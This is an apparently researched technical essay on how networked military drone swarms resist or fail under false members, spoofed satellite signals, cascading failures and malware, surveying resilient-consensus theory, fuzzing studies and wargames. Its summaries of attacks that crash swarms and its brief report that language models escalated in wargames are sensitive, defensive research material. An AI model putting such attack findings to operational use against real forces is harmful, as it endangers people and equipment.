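LeBlanc and his co-authors studied a remedy called Weighted Mean Subsequence Reduced (W-MSR), which is a filter. The designer first chooses *F*, the largest number of false neighbours that a vehicle should withstand. At each step, a vehicle sorts the values it has received. It discards the *F* largest values above its own, or all of them if there are fewer than *F*, and does the same with the *F* smallest values below its own. It then averages the remaining values with its own, which it always keeps.

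With *F* = 1, the first step for the five vehicles runs as follows.

| Honest vehicle's value | Values it hears | Values it discards | Values it averages | New value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12, 14, 16, 100 | 100 | 10, 12, 14, 16 | 13 |
| 12 | 10, 14, 16, 100 | 10 and 100 | 12, 14, 16 | 14 |
| 14 | 10, 12, 16, 100 | 10 and 100 | 12, 14, 16 | 14 |
| 16 | 10, 12, 14, 100 | 10 and 100 | 12, 14, 16 | 14 |

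The vehicle at 10 discards only one value because no other vehicle is below it. At the next step it moves from 13 to 13.75 while the others stay at 14, and the group converges on 14.

The honest average was 13, so the attack still had a small effect. Most vehicles discarded an honest 10 along with the false 100. A more plausible false value does slightly more damage. If the false vehicle always reports 16, the others settle at about 14.2. The filter guarantees that the honest vehicles' values never leave the range in which they started. LeBlanc and colleagues call this the safety condition and prove that it holds for any network layout, as long as no vehicle has more than *F* false neighbours. The possible damage therefore depends on how much the honest vehicles disagreed at the start, not on how extreme the false value is. That is good enough for a departure time, where any value between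 10 and 16 would do. For the position of a target, it is good enough only if the honest sensors' readings were already close.

The filter works without identifying which robots are sending false values, or why. *Resilient Consensus via Voronoi Communication Graphs* (2022), which applies W-MSR to robots, defines a non-cooperative robot as one that shares values it did not compute by the rule. This definition covers both broken and captured robots, so the same defence serves both safety and security.

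### How the network must be wired

Safety in this sense does not guarantee that the honest vehicles agree, because their values could stay within their starting range forever without converging. Whether they converge depends on which vehicles receive information from which others.

The usual measure of a network's strength is connectivity, the number of nodes an enemy must remove to split it. If members know the layout of the network and can compare messages that arrive by separate routes, a connectivity of 2*F* + 1 is enough to withstand *F* malicious members that each send the same false message to all their neighbours. W-MSR uses only what a vehicle hears from its neighbours, and connectivity can be a poor guide to how well such a rule resists false messages.

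LeBlanc's group demonstrate this with eight nodes in two groups of four. Each node is connected to every other node in its own group and to exactly two in the other group. An enemy would have to remove five nodes to split this network. But suppose one group starts at 10, the other starts at 20, and the designer has set *F* = 2. Each node in the first group receives two values of 20, treats them as extreme and discards them. Each node in the second group does the same with the two values of 10 it receives. The groups never agree, even though no node sends a false value.

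The measure that does work is robustness. A network is *r*-robust if, for any two non-overlapping groups of its members, at least one group contains a member with *r* or more neighbours outside that group. A stricter version gives the exact condition for *F* liars who tell everyone the same thing. For any two non-overlapping groups, one of the following must be true:

- every member of one of the groups has at least *F* + 1 neighbours outside it;
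- the two groups together contain at least *F* + 1 members that each have *F* + 1 or more neighbours outside their own group.

A member with *F* + 1 outside neighbours keeps at least one outside value after discarding *F*. If there are *F* + 1 such members, at least one is honest, and it will start to pull its group towards the other. LeBlanc and colleagues prove that W-MSR brings the honest members to agreement if the network meets this condition, called (*F* + 1, *F* + 1)-robustness, and can fail otherwise.

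A (2*F* + 1)-robust network is sufficient for a large force that might contain more than *F* liars in total but never more than *F* near any one vehicle. *A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches for Analyzing the Resilience of Networked Control* (2022) describes the stronger connectivity requirement as a tradeoff for a rule that takes little computation. The tradeoff is reasonable for small drones, which have little computing power to spare, but it requires more radio links. *Resilient Consensus with Multi-hop Communication* (2022) aims to ease the requirement by letting members use values relayed by others, as already happens in a mesh network.

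### Two-faced liars and the 3*f* + 1 bound

Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease proved around 1980 that a group without digital signatures needs at least 3*f* + 1 members to reach agreement when *f* of them may lie in any way, so tolerating one liar takes a group of four. W-MSR, however, can tolerate one liar in a group of three if the liar tells everyone the same thing.

Suppose two honest vehicles hold 10 and 20, and a third reports 100 to both. The vehicle at 10 discards the 100 and moves to 15. The vehicle at 20 discards both values it hears and stays at 20. The two then converge on 20.

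If the third vehicle reports 0 to the vehicle at 10 and 100 to the vehicle at 20, neither ever moves. The first discards 0 as too low and 20 as too high, and the second discards 10 and 100. Adding another honest vehicle lets them move. If the honest values are 10, 15 and 20, the vehicle at 10 can discard only one of the two honest values above it, so it starts to move up.

Computer scientists call a member Byzantine if it can send different lies to different neighbours. LeBlanc and colleagues reserve "malicious" for one that must send everyone the same value. W-MSR works against *F* Byzantine members if and only if the network among the honest members is (*F* + 1)-robust. When everybody hears everybody, a network of *m* members is *m*/2-robust, rounded up. The *n* − *F* honest members must then number at least 2*F* + 1, so *n* ≥ 3*F* + 1, which is also the classic theorem's requirement for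 such a network.

They differ elsewhere because the classic bound counts members and assumes that all of them can communicate directly, while robustness depends on how the members are connected. Eight vehicles are more than enough to tolerate two Byzantine members under the classic bound, yet the two groups of four failed even with no Byzantine members. The classic problem also requires every honest member to reach the same decision after a fixed number of rounds, whereas W-MSR only brings their values ever closer together.

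The kind of false messages a force should expect from a captured drone depends partly on the force's radios. A drone that broadcasts openly sends everyone the same message. If each pair of drones shares its own key, however, a captured drone can privately send each neighbour a different false message. Pairwise keys limit what an enemy learns from a capture, but they make this attack easier. Signatures help against it because two uncompromised drones can compare the signed messages they received and prove that the sender sent conflicting ones.

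### Forces that move

A drone's neighbours change as it flies. LeBlanc and colleagues prove that the network need not be robust at every moment, as long as it becomes robust again within a fixed number of steps. They also simulated a network of 14 members in which an attacker controlled the best-connected one. Plain averaging let the attacker pull the honest members' values outside their starting range, and W-MSR prevented this. When they removed about half of the links at random in nine of every ten steps, the honest members still agreed, but more slowly.

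In this theory, if jamming cuts each vehicle off from up to *k* of the neighbours it listens to, the network's robustness falls by at most *k*. A network must be 3-robust to tolerate one lying neighbour per vehicle. If each vehicle may also lose two incoming links, the network should start out 5-robust, which requires at least nine vehicles, each listening to at least five others.

Checking whether a given network is robust is much harder. Nobody had an efficient general method in 2013, so LeBlanc and colleagues had to check every pair of non-overlapping groups of members. There are about 2.4 million such pairs in a network of 14 members and about 6 × 10¹⁸ in a network of 40. Building the network by a rule that preserves robustness avoids this check. If a network can withstand *F* members that each send the same false data to everyone, it still can after a new member joins, provided the new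 member receives data from at least 2*F* + 1 existing members. To keep the network able to withstand one such member, each new drone needs to receive data from at least three existing members.

The joining rule does not help when drones already in the force fly apart, and recent work has concentrated on that problem. *Maintaining Strong r-Robustness in Reconfigurable Multi-Robot Networks using Control Barrier Functions* (2024) limits the robots' movement to keep the network robust. A control barrier function is a formula that restricts a robot's motion so that some quantity stays on the safe side of a threshold. It commonly prevents collisions, and here it keeps the network sufficiently connected. The followers must adopt their leaders' value even if each follower has up to *F* malicious neighbours. The guarantee requires every possible group of followers to include a member with at least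 2*F* + 1 neighbours outside the group. The group of all followers has only leaders outside it, so the force needs at least 2*F* + 1 leaders. The filter would discard a single commander's signal as an outlier.

*Distributed Resilience-Aware Control in Multi-Robot Networks* (2025) addresses the same problem with controllers that run on the robots themselves. It identifies the difficulty of computing robustness as an obstacle to using the theory in robot teams. *Minimal Construction of Graphs with Maximum Robustness* (2025) looks for the network layout that gives the most robustness with the fewest links. Military designers have an extra reason to limit links, because each one involves transmissions that an enemy can detect. If each of the nine vehicles above needs five neighbours, the network must have at least 23 of the 36 possible links.

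Neither line of work resolves a tactical conflict. The network is more robust when vehicles stay within radio range of many others, but they may have to spread out to search a wide area or because of the threat of artillery.

### Who chooses *F*?

W-MSR's proofs already allow for false members that may work together and that know the entire network and the honest members' intentions. But the assumed limit on the number of false members, *F*, is doubtful, because the designer sets it in advance while the enemy decides how many drones to attack, and a shared software flaw could make every drone false at once.

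The filter also assumes that each member has only one identity. If all the drones share a key, an enemy who captures one can pose as ten and outvote the honest neighbours.

False satellite signals cause a different problem, because they can mislead many honest drones in the same way. Suppose such signals shift the position reports of three drones out of five by 400 metres, while the other two report correctly. If all five follow W-MSR with *F* = 1, they converge on a position about 267 metres from the true one. This result still meets the algorithm's guarantees, since it lies within the range of the starting values. In the theory, all five drones count as honest because they follow the rule, even though three of them started from a wrong position.

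### Cascades between networks that need each other

In the consensus model, a false member keeps running and spreads bad values. Another model describes how breakdowns spread between two networks that depend on each other. For example, relay drones carry messages between ground stations, and the stations guide the drones. If some drones crash, some stations lose contact and can no longer guide other drones, which then fail too.

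Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2009), in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, had power stations and computers in mind. A power station needs computers to control it, and the computers need electricity. Their model makes the following assumptions:

1. Networks A and B have the same large number of nodes. Within each network, links join nodes at random, with an average of *k* links per node.
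2. Every node in A depends on one partner in B, and that partner depends on it.
3. An initial failure removes nodes of A at random, leaving a fraction *p*. The partners of the removed nodes fail as well.
4. A node works only if it belongs to the main connected cluster of its own network. Nodes cut off from that cluster fail and take their partners with them.
5. Those losses can cut off more nodes in the other network, and the process goes back and forth until it stops.

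For a single network without partners, the fraction *P* of nodes still working at the end satisfies

*P* = *p*(1 − e^(−*kP*))

The term e^(−*kP*) is the probability that none of a node's links leads to the surviving cluster. For two interdependent networks, the equation of Buldyrev and colleagues reduces to

*P* = *p*(1 − e^(−*kP*))²

The square appears because a node now has to stay connected in both networks. This requirement greatly lowers the loss that the system can survive. The pair keeps a working core only if *p* is above about 2.4554/*k*, compared with 1/*k* for a single network.

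With four links per node, the single network can lose up to 75 per cent of its nodes at random before its core disappears, while the interdependent pair collapses after losing about 39 per cent. The single network's core shrinks gradually to nothing, but the pair still has about 31 per cent of its nodes working at the threshold and none just beyond it.

In the model, if 35 per cent of the relay drones crash, 46 per cent of both networks keeps working. If 40 per cent crash, both networks eventually fail completely, although a single network would have kept 53 per cent working. The collapse takes many rounds. The working share drops from 60 per cent to 53, 43, 39 and 36 per cent in the first four. The decline slows near 30 per cent, where an operator could easily believe that the worst was over, and then speeds up again.

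Hubs, the few nodes with very many links, make a single network more resistant to random failures. Buldyrev's group found that they make interdependent networks less resistant when the average number of links stays the same, because a hub in one network may depend on a poorly connected node in the other. A force with a few well-connected relay drones could have this weakness if each relay depends on one vulnerable ground station.

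Simulations with 128,000 nodes agreed closely with the formulas, which confirms the algebra but doesn't show that a military force behaves like the model. The threshold is also sharp only in very large networks. In a network of *N* nodes, the outcome varies randomly by an amount of the order of 1/√*N*, which is 0.3 per cent for 128,000 nodes but 16 per cent for forty, so the same percentage loss might destroy one force of forty drones but not another.

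One-to-one dependence is the least realistic assumption. *On Hardening Problems in Critical Infrastructure Systems* (2017) describes a control centre that needs two particular communication components, at least one of two others, and one of two sets of power equipment. Similarly, a command post that can use either a relay drone or a satellite survives the loss of one, which the simple model does not allow. *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (2010), a lecture on the theory, also covers networks in which only some nodes depend on a partner. Dependencies can also change over time, as when a vehicle switches to a nearer relay. *Robustness and Vulnerability of Networks with Dynamical Dependency Groups* notes that earlier work treated them as fixed.

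The model's fourth assumption is that a drone has failed once it loses contact with the main cluster. But an autonomous drone that can hold its position and keep relaying for ten minutes without guidance gives the ground stations time to recover, which might stop a cascade that the formula predicts. The 39 per cent threshold applies to accidents and could be far too optimistic for a planned attack, because an enemy would not choose its targets at random.

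### Joining two networks that are safe apart

Malicious software spreads much like an infection, since it passes from node to node and defenders can remove it. In *Emergent Behavior in Cybersecurity*, Xu (2014) uses a simple model of this kind to show that joining two networks can create a problem neither had alone.

Let *β* be the chance that defenders find and clean an infected node in one time step, and *γ* the chance that an infected node infects a given neighbour in that step. How easily an infection spreads also depends on how the nodes are connected, which is measured by λ₁, the largest eigenvalue of the network's adjacency matrix. The defenders eventually eliminate the infection if λ₁ is less than *β*/*γ*, but cannot if it is greater. In a network of *n* nodes where any node can attack any other, λ₁ equals *n* − 1.

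Suppose two units have ten vehicles each, with *β* = 0.6 and *γ* = 0.04, so that the limit *β*/*γ* is 15. Each unit has λ₁ = 9, which is below the limit, so it can clear an infection. If the units join so that every vehicle can reach every other, λ₁ rises to 19 and the infection persists. This risk is emergent because joining the units creates it without weakening any vehicle's defences.

The same formula supports the use of gateways. If only one vehicle in each unit can communicate with the other unit, λ₁ is about 9.1, well below the limit. The units can share information through that link with almost no added risk in this model. However, Xu assumes that *β* and *γ* stay the same after the networks join. In practice, two owners may respond to an infection more slowly than one, and no force knows *γ* for an attack it has not yet seen.

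### Partial failures and functional dependency

Equipment often gets worse without failing completely. For example, a camera with a dirty lens still detects some trucks. Functional dependency network analysis (FDNA) calculates how such partial losses pass from one system to the next. Garvey and Pinto designed it for managers of large government programmes, who need to know how problems with one supplier would affect the capabilities that depend on that supplier (*Introduction to Functional Dependency Network Analysis*, 2009).

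Every node has an operability *P* between 0 (useless) and 100 (fully effective). Two numbers describe each dependency. The strength, α, is the share of its full performance that a receiver gains from the supplier. The criticality, β, limits how far the receiver's operability can exceed the supplier's. (This β has nothing to do with the cleaning rate in Xu's model.)

Garvey and Pinto explain the difference between the strength and criticality of a dependency with a factory machine that needs coolant. Without coolant, the machine makes 80 widgets an hour instead of 120. Its owners value that lower output at 55 points out of 100. Coolant therefore adds 45 points, so the strength of the dependency is 0.45. But a machine that runs without coolant gradually wears out until it makes nothing, so β, which measures criticality by the level to which the machine eventually falls, is zero.

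For a receiver *j* with several suppliers *i*, the equations are

strength term: *S*ⱼ = the average over all suppliers of αᵢⱼ*P*ᵢ + 100(1 − αᵢⱼ)

criticality term: *C*ⱼ = the smallest value of *P*ᵢ + βᵢⱼ

operability: *P*ⱼ = the smaller of *S*ⱼ and *C*ⱼ

Suppose an armed vehicle depends on a sensor drone, with α = 0.85 and β = 15, and on a command link, with α = 0.9 and β = 10. The numbers come from an example by Garvey and Pinto in which the suppliers are government programmes. The link works perfectly, so its operability is 100, but the drone's camera has deteriorated and its operability is 50. The drone contributes 0.85 × 50 + 15 = 57.5 to the strength term and the link contributes 0.9 × 100 + 10 = 100, so the average is 78.75. The criticality term is the smaller of 50 + 15 and 100 + 10, which is 65. The vehicle's operability is the smaller of the two terms, 65.

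| Drone's operability | Strength term | Criticality term | Vehicle's operability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 110 | 100 |
| 75 | 89.4 | 90 | 89.4 |
| 50 | 78.8 | 65 | 65 |
| 25 | 68.1 | 40 | 40 |
| 0 | 57.5 | 15 | 15 |

A slightly worse sensor has little effect on the vehicle. Until the drone falls to about 74, the vehicle loses less than half a point for each point the drone loses. Below that, the criticality term determines the vehicle's level, and the vehicle loses a full point for each point the drone loses. Extrapolating from a test with a mildly degraded camera would therefore underestimate the effect of a badly degraded one.

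DeLaurentis, Marais and colleagues (2013), in *Assessing Impact of Distributions and Dependencies in Analysis of Alternatives*, adapted the method to systems of systems for the US Department of Defense. One of their examples is a coastal force of ships, helicopters and uncrewed craft that hunts boats, mines and submarines. In one of the three versions they compared, the mine-hunting and submarine-hunting helicopters could do each other's work, and that version kept more of its ability to engage mines after losing a helicopter. The other two regained some of that ability if uncrewed craft could switch from finding mines to attacking them. The comparison left out cost and the probability of each loss, so it is not enough to decide which version a navy should buy.

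Attacks on links can do more damage than attacks on equipment. In a similar naval scenario, Guariniello and DeLaurentis, in *Communications, information, and cybersecurity in Systems-of-Systems*, reduced one node or link at a time to 25 per cent and calculated the effect on an aircraft carrier. The most damaging node reduced the carrier's operability by about 32 per cent, the most damaging link by 55 per cent, and the least important link by only about 2 per cent. A commander with a limited budget for protection could use such a ranking to choose what to protect. Servi and Garvey (2017), in *Deriving Global Criticality Conditions from Local Dependencies Using Functional Dependency Network Analysis*, developed the method further to identify critical nodes and links.

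However, the rankings depend on α and β, which are hard to know. DeLaurentis and colleagues suggest taking them from expert judgement, simulations or experiments. If an expert had set the vehicle's β for the drone at 40 instead of 15, the result for a half-effective drone would be 79 instead of 65. α and β may also differ at night, in rain or against another enemy. An analyst should at least vary them and see whether the ranking changes. The calculation runs from suppliers to receivers, so it suits a chain from sensor to weapon better than the loop between relay drones and ground stations.

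FDNA does not naturally represent a supplier whose equipment works well but whose output is wrong. An analyst who rates the sensor drone by the condition of its equipment will give it 100 even when false satellite signals have shifted its reports, and will calculate that the vehicle is fully effective. To get a better answer, the analyst would have to rate the drone by the accuracy of its reports.

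## Simulations, robot experiments and wargames

The equations in the previous section reduce each vehicle to a few numbers. In a simulation or robot experiment, the machines also move, sense and get in one another's way, so researchers can find failures that nobody anticipated when writing the equations.

### Searching for flaws in swarm algorithms

A swarm's simple rules can conflict, for example when a drone would hit an obstacle by staying near its neighbours. Designers adjust the strength of each rule until the swarm flies well in the situations they have thought of. Researchers use fuzzing to find situations the designers missed. In this kind of automated testing, a program tries many unusual inputs and concentrates on those that bring the system closer to failure.

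In *SWARMFLAWFINDER* (2022), Jung, Ahad and colleagues tested four published algorithms with simulated swarms of 4, 8, 10 and 15 drones. Their program flew outside drones near the swarm, without touching it, for 24 hours per algorithm. A mission counted as a failure if it took about twice as long as usual, or if a member of the swarm hit an obstacle or another member.

Researchers found 42 flaws in drone swarm algorithms, and the algorithms' developers confirmed all of them. In one algorithm, drones bid for search tasks, but the auction did not exclude crashed drones, so it could assign a task to one and wait indefinitely for the result. In another, the rule that pulls a straggler back to the swarm grew so strong with distance that it overrode the rule for avoiding walls. An ordinary accident could trigger either flaw, with no enemy involved.

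The repairs also interfered with one another. Six faults in one algorithm caused 1,554 failed missions in a day of testing. Jung and colleagues wrote a repair for each fault, and each worked when they tested it alone. With all six in place, 104 missions still failed. One repair made the drones wait for any that had fallen behind, another made them avoid obstacles more strongly, and together they left the swarm stuck. After the researchers retuned the repairs, another 24 hours of testing produced no failures.

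Yao, Dash and Pattabiraman (2023) studied false satellite-navigation signals that mislead a single member of a swarm. Their tool, SwarmFuzz, shifts one simulated drone's position reading by 5 or 10 metres, an error that a drone flying alone can usually tolerate. Neighbouring drones adjust to the false position, and one may leave its safe path and crash. The tool ignores crashes by the misled drone itself. It found a way to make another drone crash in a flocking algorithm from Tamás Vicsek's research group in 21 per cent of missions with five drones and a 5-metre error, and in 74 per cent with fifteen drones and a 10-metre error.

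The same tool found nothing in a second algorithm, by Reza Olfati-Saber and Richard Murray. The three researchers then built a better search. *Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms* (Yao, Dash and Pattabiraman, 2026) reports tests of it on both algorithms, with 100 missions for each combination of swarm size and error. The table gives the percentage of missions in which the search made a drone other than the misled one crash or stop making progress. Without the false signals, no mission had a collision.

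| Drones in the swarm | Vicsek, 5 m error | Vicsek, 10 m error | Olfati-Saber, 5 m error | Olfati-Saber, 10 m error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 28 | 49 | 61 | 75 |
| 10 | 42 | 65 | 87 | 99 |
| 15 | 83 | 94 | 97 | 100 |

The algorithm that had seemed immune proved more fragile than the other. Finding no failures in such a search is therefore weak evidence of safety, because the search may have missed some.

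The table shows that, with fifteen drones and a 10-metre error, a search with full knowledge of the mission could find at least one harmful case in 94 per cent of missions with the Vicsek algorithm and in all of them with the Olfati-Saber algorithm. It does not show that every such error brings down a drone. A search that picked its cases at random succeeded in only 8 per cent of missions with five drones and a 10-metre error in the Vicsek algorithm. Larger swarms did worse throughout, which Yao and colleagues attribute to crowding. Swarms of every size started within the same distance of the starting point, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of numbers from the effect of density. A larger swarm also gives the search more pairs of a misled drone and a possible victim to try, with 20 pairs among five drones and 210 among fifteen.

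The consensus methods of the previous section do not help here, because the drones all receive the same false position and so already agree on it. Yao and colleagues recommend checking satellite positions against each drone's other sensors and allowing for sensor errors when tuning the swarm's rules.

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *RSFuzz*, returned to interference by an outside drone. They tested three algorithms with swarms of 4 to 20 drones and ran 2,000 missions for each setting. Without interference, 2 to 6 per cent of missions failed. The failure rate rose to between 52 and 99.5 per cent when their program placed one outside drone where it would do most harm. Most of the increase came from the drone's placement. In one swarm of four, 90 per cent of missions failed when the program chose the placement, but only 14 per cent failed when the interference was random.

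As that swarm grew from four drones to eight, collisions between its own members rose from 10 to 68 per cent of all failures. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to an algorithm that handles one safety constraint at a time, even though a crowded drone has to avoid the intruder, an obstacle and several neighbours at once. Their search found 24 distinct failures in this algorithm, compared with 20 for Jung's tool, but it missed three of those 20, in which the swarm stalled or slowed down, so a buyer would benefit from running more than one search.

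False messages can have similar effects. *Automated Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Multi-Robot Navigation Systems* (Yeke, Pant and colleagues, 2025) tested two collision-avoidance algorithms in two simulators and on small real drones. It found five design flaws, and a single piece of false data could push robots off course or make them collide.

The failure rates in these studies are probably a poor guide to military products. Jung and colleagues began with 46 algorithms whose code was available. Twenty would not run, and 22 more either involved no real cooperation or could not accept an outside object. One of the remaining four came from a master's thesis, and Zhou's group reused it. Another algorithm in Zhou's tests had no rule to keep the drones apart, so the researchers stopped counting collisions between them. Companies may test their software more thoroughly, but their drones also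 have to balance conflicting rules, which is where many of the flaws arose.

### Robots that mislead their own swarm

A compromised member can do harm without causing a crash by feeding false readings into a shared estimate. Strobel, Pacheco and Dorigo (2023), in *Robot swarms neutralize harmful Byzantine robots using a blockchain-based token economy*, tested a defence on up to 24 small wheeled robots. The robots wandered over a 1.9-metre-square floor of black and white tiles and had to agree on the share of white tiles, which was 25%. Up to nine robots always reported zero. If nine of 24 robots did this, a plain average would be about 15.6%.

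As a defence, every robot keeps a copy of a blockchain, a shared record that the robots can extend only by majority agreement.

1. Each robot receives tokens at lengthening intervals and has to spend some to submit a reading.
2. A program on the ledger compares the reading with the others and rejects it if it is too far from them.
3. Robots whose readings pass this check earn more tokens.
4. A robot that keeps submitting false readings runs out of tokens and loses its influence.

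With nine false robots out of 24, or 37.5 per cent, the median error stayed below 2.2 percentage points. The 3*f* + 1 bound would allow only seven false robots in a group of 24, but it applies to unsigned messages and to false robots that send the most damaging reports possible. The false robots here signed their messages and used one simple kind of false report. Strobel and colleagues acknowledge that smarter false robots could evade their rules.

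The scheme slows agreement because rejecting readings leaves fewer good ones to settle the estimate, and agreement took longer as the number of false robots rose. It also needs regular communication. In a simulated ten-hour run with 120 robots, each robot sent an average of 2.11 kilobytes per second and stored about 74 megabytes by the end. This rate is less than 1 per cent of what the robots' Wi-Fi can carry, but it is as much data as sending ten of the 200-byte target reports described earlier every second, which would be hard to reconcile with radio silence.

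Since every robot holds the whole ledger, investigators could reconstruct a mission from a single surviving robot. An enemy who captured one could do the same, unless the force encrypted the ledger and kept the key elsewhere. Keeping a full copy on every robot conflicts with the advice to store as little as possible on an expendable drone.

Honest robots can also be penalized. In one simulated run with 18 of them, two sent inaccurate readings early on and earned much less than the others for the rest of the run. The floor never changed during these experiments, which made outliers easy to judge. In a battle, the first drone to see a new enemy column would also look like an outlier. Strobel and colleagues suggest using more sophisticated rules when the surroundings change.

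In these experiments, 24 robots agreed faster than eight in the same arena. When the arena grew with the swarm, going from eight simulated robots to 120 less than doubled the time to agreement, and the median error stayed below 3 points. Extra members help when robots pool their readings, but in the flocking simulations they gave each drone more neighbours to avoid. A force that uses the same drones for both purposes gets both effects, so whether adding drones makes it safer depends on the task.

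Strobel's robots belonged to a fixed group, which is unrealistic for a system of systems whose members come and go. *Self-governed access control in open robot swarms using a blockchain-based DAO* (2026) studies swarms that expel suspect members and admit replacements. In the physical demonstrations, each swarm started with eight robots in one square metre and could grow to 24. The robots checked for bad behaviour every two and a half minutes, and replacements entered two minutes after a removal. There were four demonstrations, which tested simple and smarter false robots once under each of two settings. This is enough to try the procedure on real hardware but not to estimate how often it expels the wrong robot.

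### Simulating accidents to find hazards

Safety engineers use simulation to look for hazards while a force is still being designed. In *System of systems hazard analysis using simulation and machine learning*, Alexander, Kazakov and Kelly (2006) address the problem that failures in a system of systems can lead to accidents in many complicated ways. They use agent-based simulation, in which each vehicle, sensor or commander is a separate piece of software that acts on what it perceives. The analyst varies the faults and conditions, records the resulting accidents and traces their causes.

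For the force of four, an analyst might list twelve things that could go wrong, such as a late report, a wrong height or a lost link. Simulating each fault alone, in every pair and in every set of three takes 298 runs. Repeating those in 20 kinds of weather and terrain brings the total to 5,960. If a run lasts a minute, 50 processors finish the work in two hours.

Suppose that in 90 of those runs the vehicle fires at the wrong place. A machine-learning program looks for the simplest conditions that distinguish these runs from the rest. It might find that most of the accidents happen when the target report is more than three minutes old and dust blocks the vehicle's camera. Either condition alone is tolerable. The analyst must then replay one of the runs step by step, because the pattern could be a quirk of the simulator. In the replay, the analyst discovers that the vehicle's software treats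 an empty picture as confirmation that nothing is wrong, so the engineers now know which rule to change.

The analyst tried every combination equally often, but some faults are common in real operations and others are rare, so the 90 accidents do not imply an accident rate of 1.5 per cent. The method also cannot find an accident whose causes are missing from the model. If the model had left out dust, none of the 5,960 runs would have revealed the problem.

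Larger systems have too many combinations to try them all. A project led by the University of York with Dutch partners used search algorithms to reconfigure air-traffic simulations, aiming to find hazardous situations automatically and trace how each one developed. In *Evolving Test Environments to Identify Faults in Swarm Robotics Algorithms*, Wei, Timmis and Alexander (2017) applied a related idea to swarms by evolving the environments used to test them. In this kind of evolution, a program keeps the environments that cause the most trouble and varies them to produce the next generation. Wei and colleagues wanted better tests because engineers often assume, with little evidence, that swarms are dependable.

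A simulation can also run alongside the real force. A digital twin is a virtual copy of a machine that exchanges data with the original, so that it reflects the machine's current wear, damage and position. A commander could use linked twins of drones and ground stations to test a change before ordering it. But errors in the data would make the twin inaccurate. For example, if a drone reported a false position, its twin would be in the same wrong place.

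*Systems of Twinned Systems* (Adesanya, Castro Silva and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 80 studies that combine digital twins with systems of systems and found very little testing of security.

| How the study treated security | Number of studies |
|---|---|
| Did not address it | 32 |
| Mentioned it | 24 |
| Addressed it in the architecture | 19 |
| Modelled it explicitly | 2 |
| Evaluated or validated it, for example by simulated attack | 3 |

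Reliability was validated no more often, in three cases, although 41 studies addressed it in the architecture. Twenty-eight studies did not consider emergent behaviour, which is odd for work on systems of systems. Only one of the 80 described a fully operational system, and all the military work was at an early stage. The review covers civilian fields such as manufacturing and includes only published, peer-reviewed research, so armed forces may have done tests that it does not include. Still, buyers should ask a supplier that has a digital twin whether anybody has attacked it.

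### When opposing forces interact

Simulations so far have mostly involved one side's machines. When two autonomous forces meet, each side's software reacts to the other's, and together they form a system that nobody designed and nobody can test beforehand, because neither side will share its software with the other.

The US stock market crash of 6 May 2010 may be a warning for networked autonomous forces. Share prices plunged within minutes and soon regained most of the loss. US regulators traced the crash to an automated program selling $4.1 billion of futures contracts in an already volatile market. High-speed trading programs bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them, often to one another. The programs were following their instructions. A five-second trading pause on the futures exchange stopped prices falling there.

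Some writers on deterrence fear a military equivalent, a "flash war". *Algorithmic Stability*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the concern that the speed of autonomous weapons could lead to inadvertent escalation, in which a side acts on purpose but does not expect the other to treat the act as an escalation. A 2023 article from NDU Press, the US National Defense University's publisher, distinguishes this from accidental escalation, which starts with an event that nobody intended, such as a misfire.

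Two defensive rules are enough to cause inadvertent escalation. Suppose each side's software keeps two more drones near a border than the enemy has there. Both sides start with ten. One side launches two more, the other launches four in response, and each later response raises the larger total by two. If the software responds every five seconds, one side has 130 drones at the border after five minutes. If a person must approve each response and takes ten minutes to do so, neither side has responded by then. Neither side could find this problem by testing its own software alone.

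In 2020 researchers at RAND, a US research organisation, published *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, a study based on a wargame. The speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation in the game. Players also changed their systems' degree of autonomy to show resolve, much as a government might put its forces on alert. The researchers concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially an opponent's attempts to de-escalate. They described the study as exploratory and recommended more games.

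The comparison with the stock market has weaknesses. Trading programs can complete thousands of deals in a second, but a drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour needs six minutes to cover ten kilometres. Ammunition runs out, and a clash between drones does not become a war unless leaders let it. These differences may give people time to intervene. However, military escalation is harder to halt and reverse in other ways. An exchange can pause trading for everyone and cancel some of the trades, but opposing forces have no authority that can stop both sides, and a sinking cannot be undone. The analogy supports the claim that sound programs can escalate together, but it cannot be used to estimate how likely that is between armed forces.

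Wargames also have trouble estimating the probability of escalation. If half of all such games ended in escalation, there would still be a one-in-eight chance that three independent games all did. Adding players does not solve this, because twenty people playing one game together produce only one outcome. A game can usefully show designers that a chain of events is possible and how people might reason their way into it, but estimating its probability requires many independent games.

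A wargame's rules also shape its results. Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues (2020), in *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence*, adapted a commercial tabletop game to compare remotely operated vehicles with fully autonomous ones in company-sized battles. They had to write new rules and combat statistics for vehicles that did not yet exist. If those statistics make the autonomous vehicle quick to fire, its speed in the game only reflects what they assumed.

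Language models have made it cheaper to play many games. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) compared such models with 107 national security experts in a wargame and found differences in behaviour, so researchers cannot simply substitute the models for people. Other researchers have let models play against each other. One explanation for escalation in those games is that the models' training text contains much more reasoning for escalation than against it. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* proposes instead that the game's objectives determine how far the models escalate. In that study, the researchers left out specified goals and let the models describe their moves freely, whereas an earlier study had offered a menu of options. They ran only three cases a few times each, and they acknowledge that they cannot tell which explanation is right or which change mattered.

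These language models play leaders or their advisers. The software that steers a drone or aims a gun is usually much narrower, so a language model's choices in a crisis are poor evidence of how two drone forces would react to each other in the first ten seconds of contact. To study that, researchers would have to connect simulations of both sides' control software and vary the enemy's rules widely, because they can only guess what those rules are.

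### From the simulator to the field

Flaws that appear in simulation should be checked on real machines. Zhou's and Yeke's groups did so with palm-sized drones and reproduced some of the failures. Strobel and colleagues ran the same experiments in simulation and on real robots. The results did not differ substantially with up to 24 robots, which gives some support to their simulations of 120. But these were slow robots on a flat indoor floor, communicating over a distance of ten centimetres, so the comparison does not show whether simulations of aircraft in a crosswind would be accurate.

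Yao's group left out wind and environmental noise and kept the obstacles fixed. These simplifications could bias the results in either direction. Wind might spoil a carefully timed disturbance, so an attack that works in the simulator could fail outdoors. It might also push a crowded swarm into a collision without any attack.

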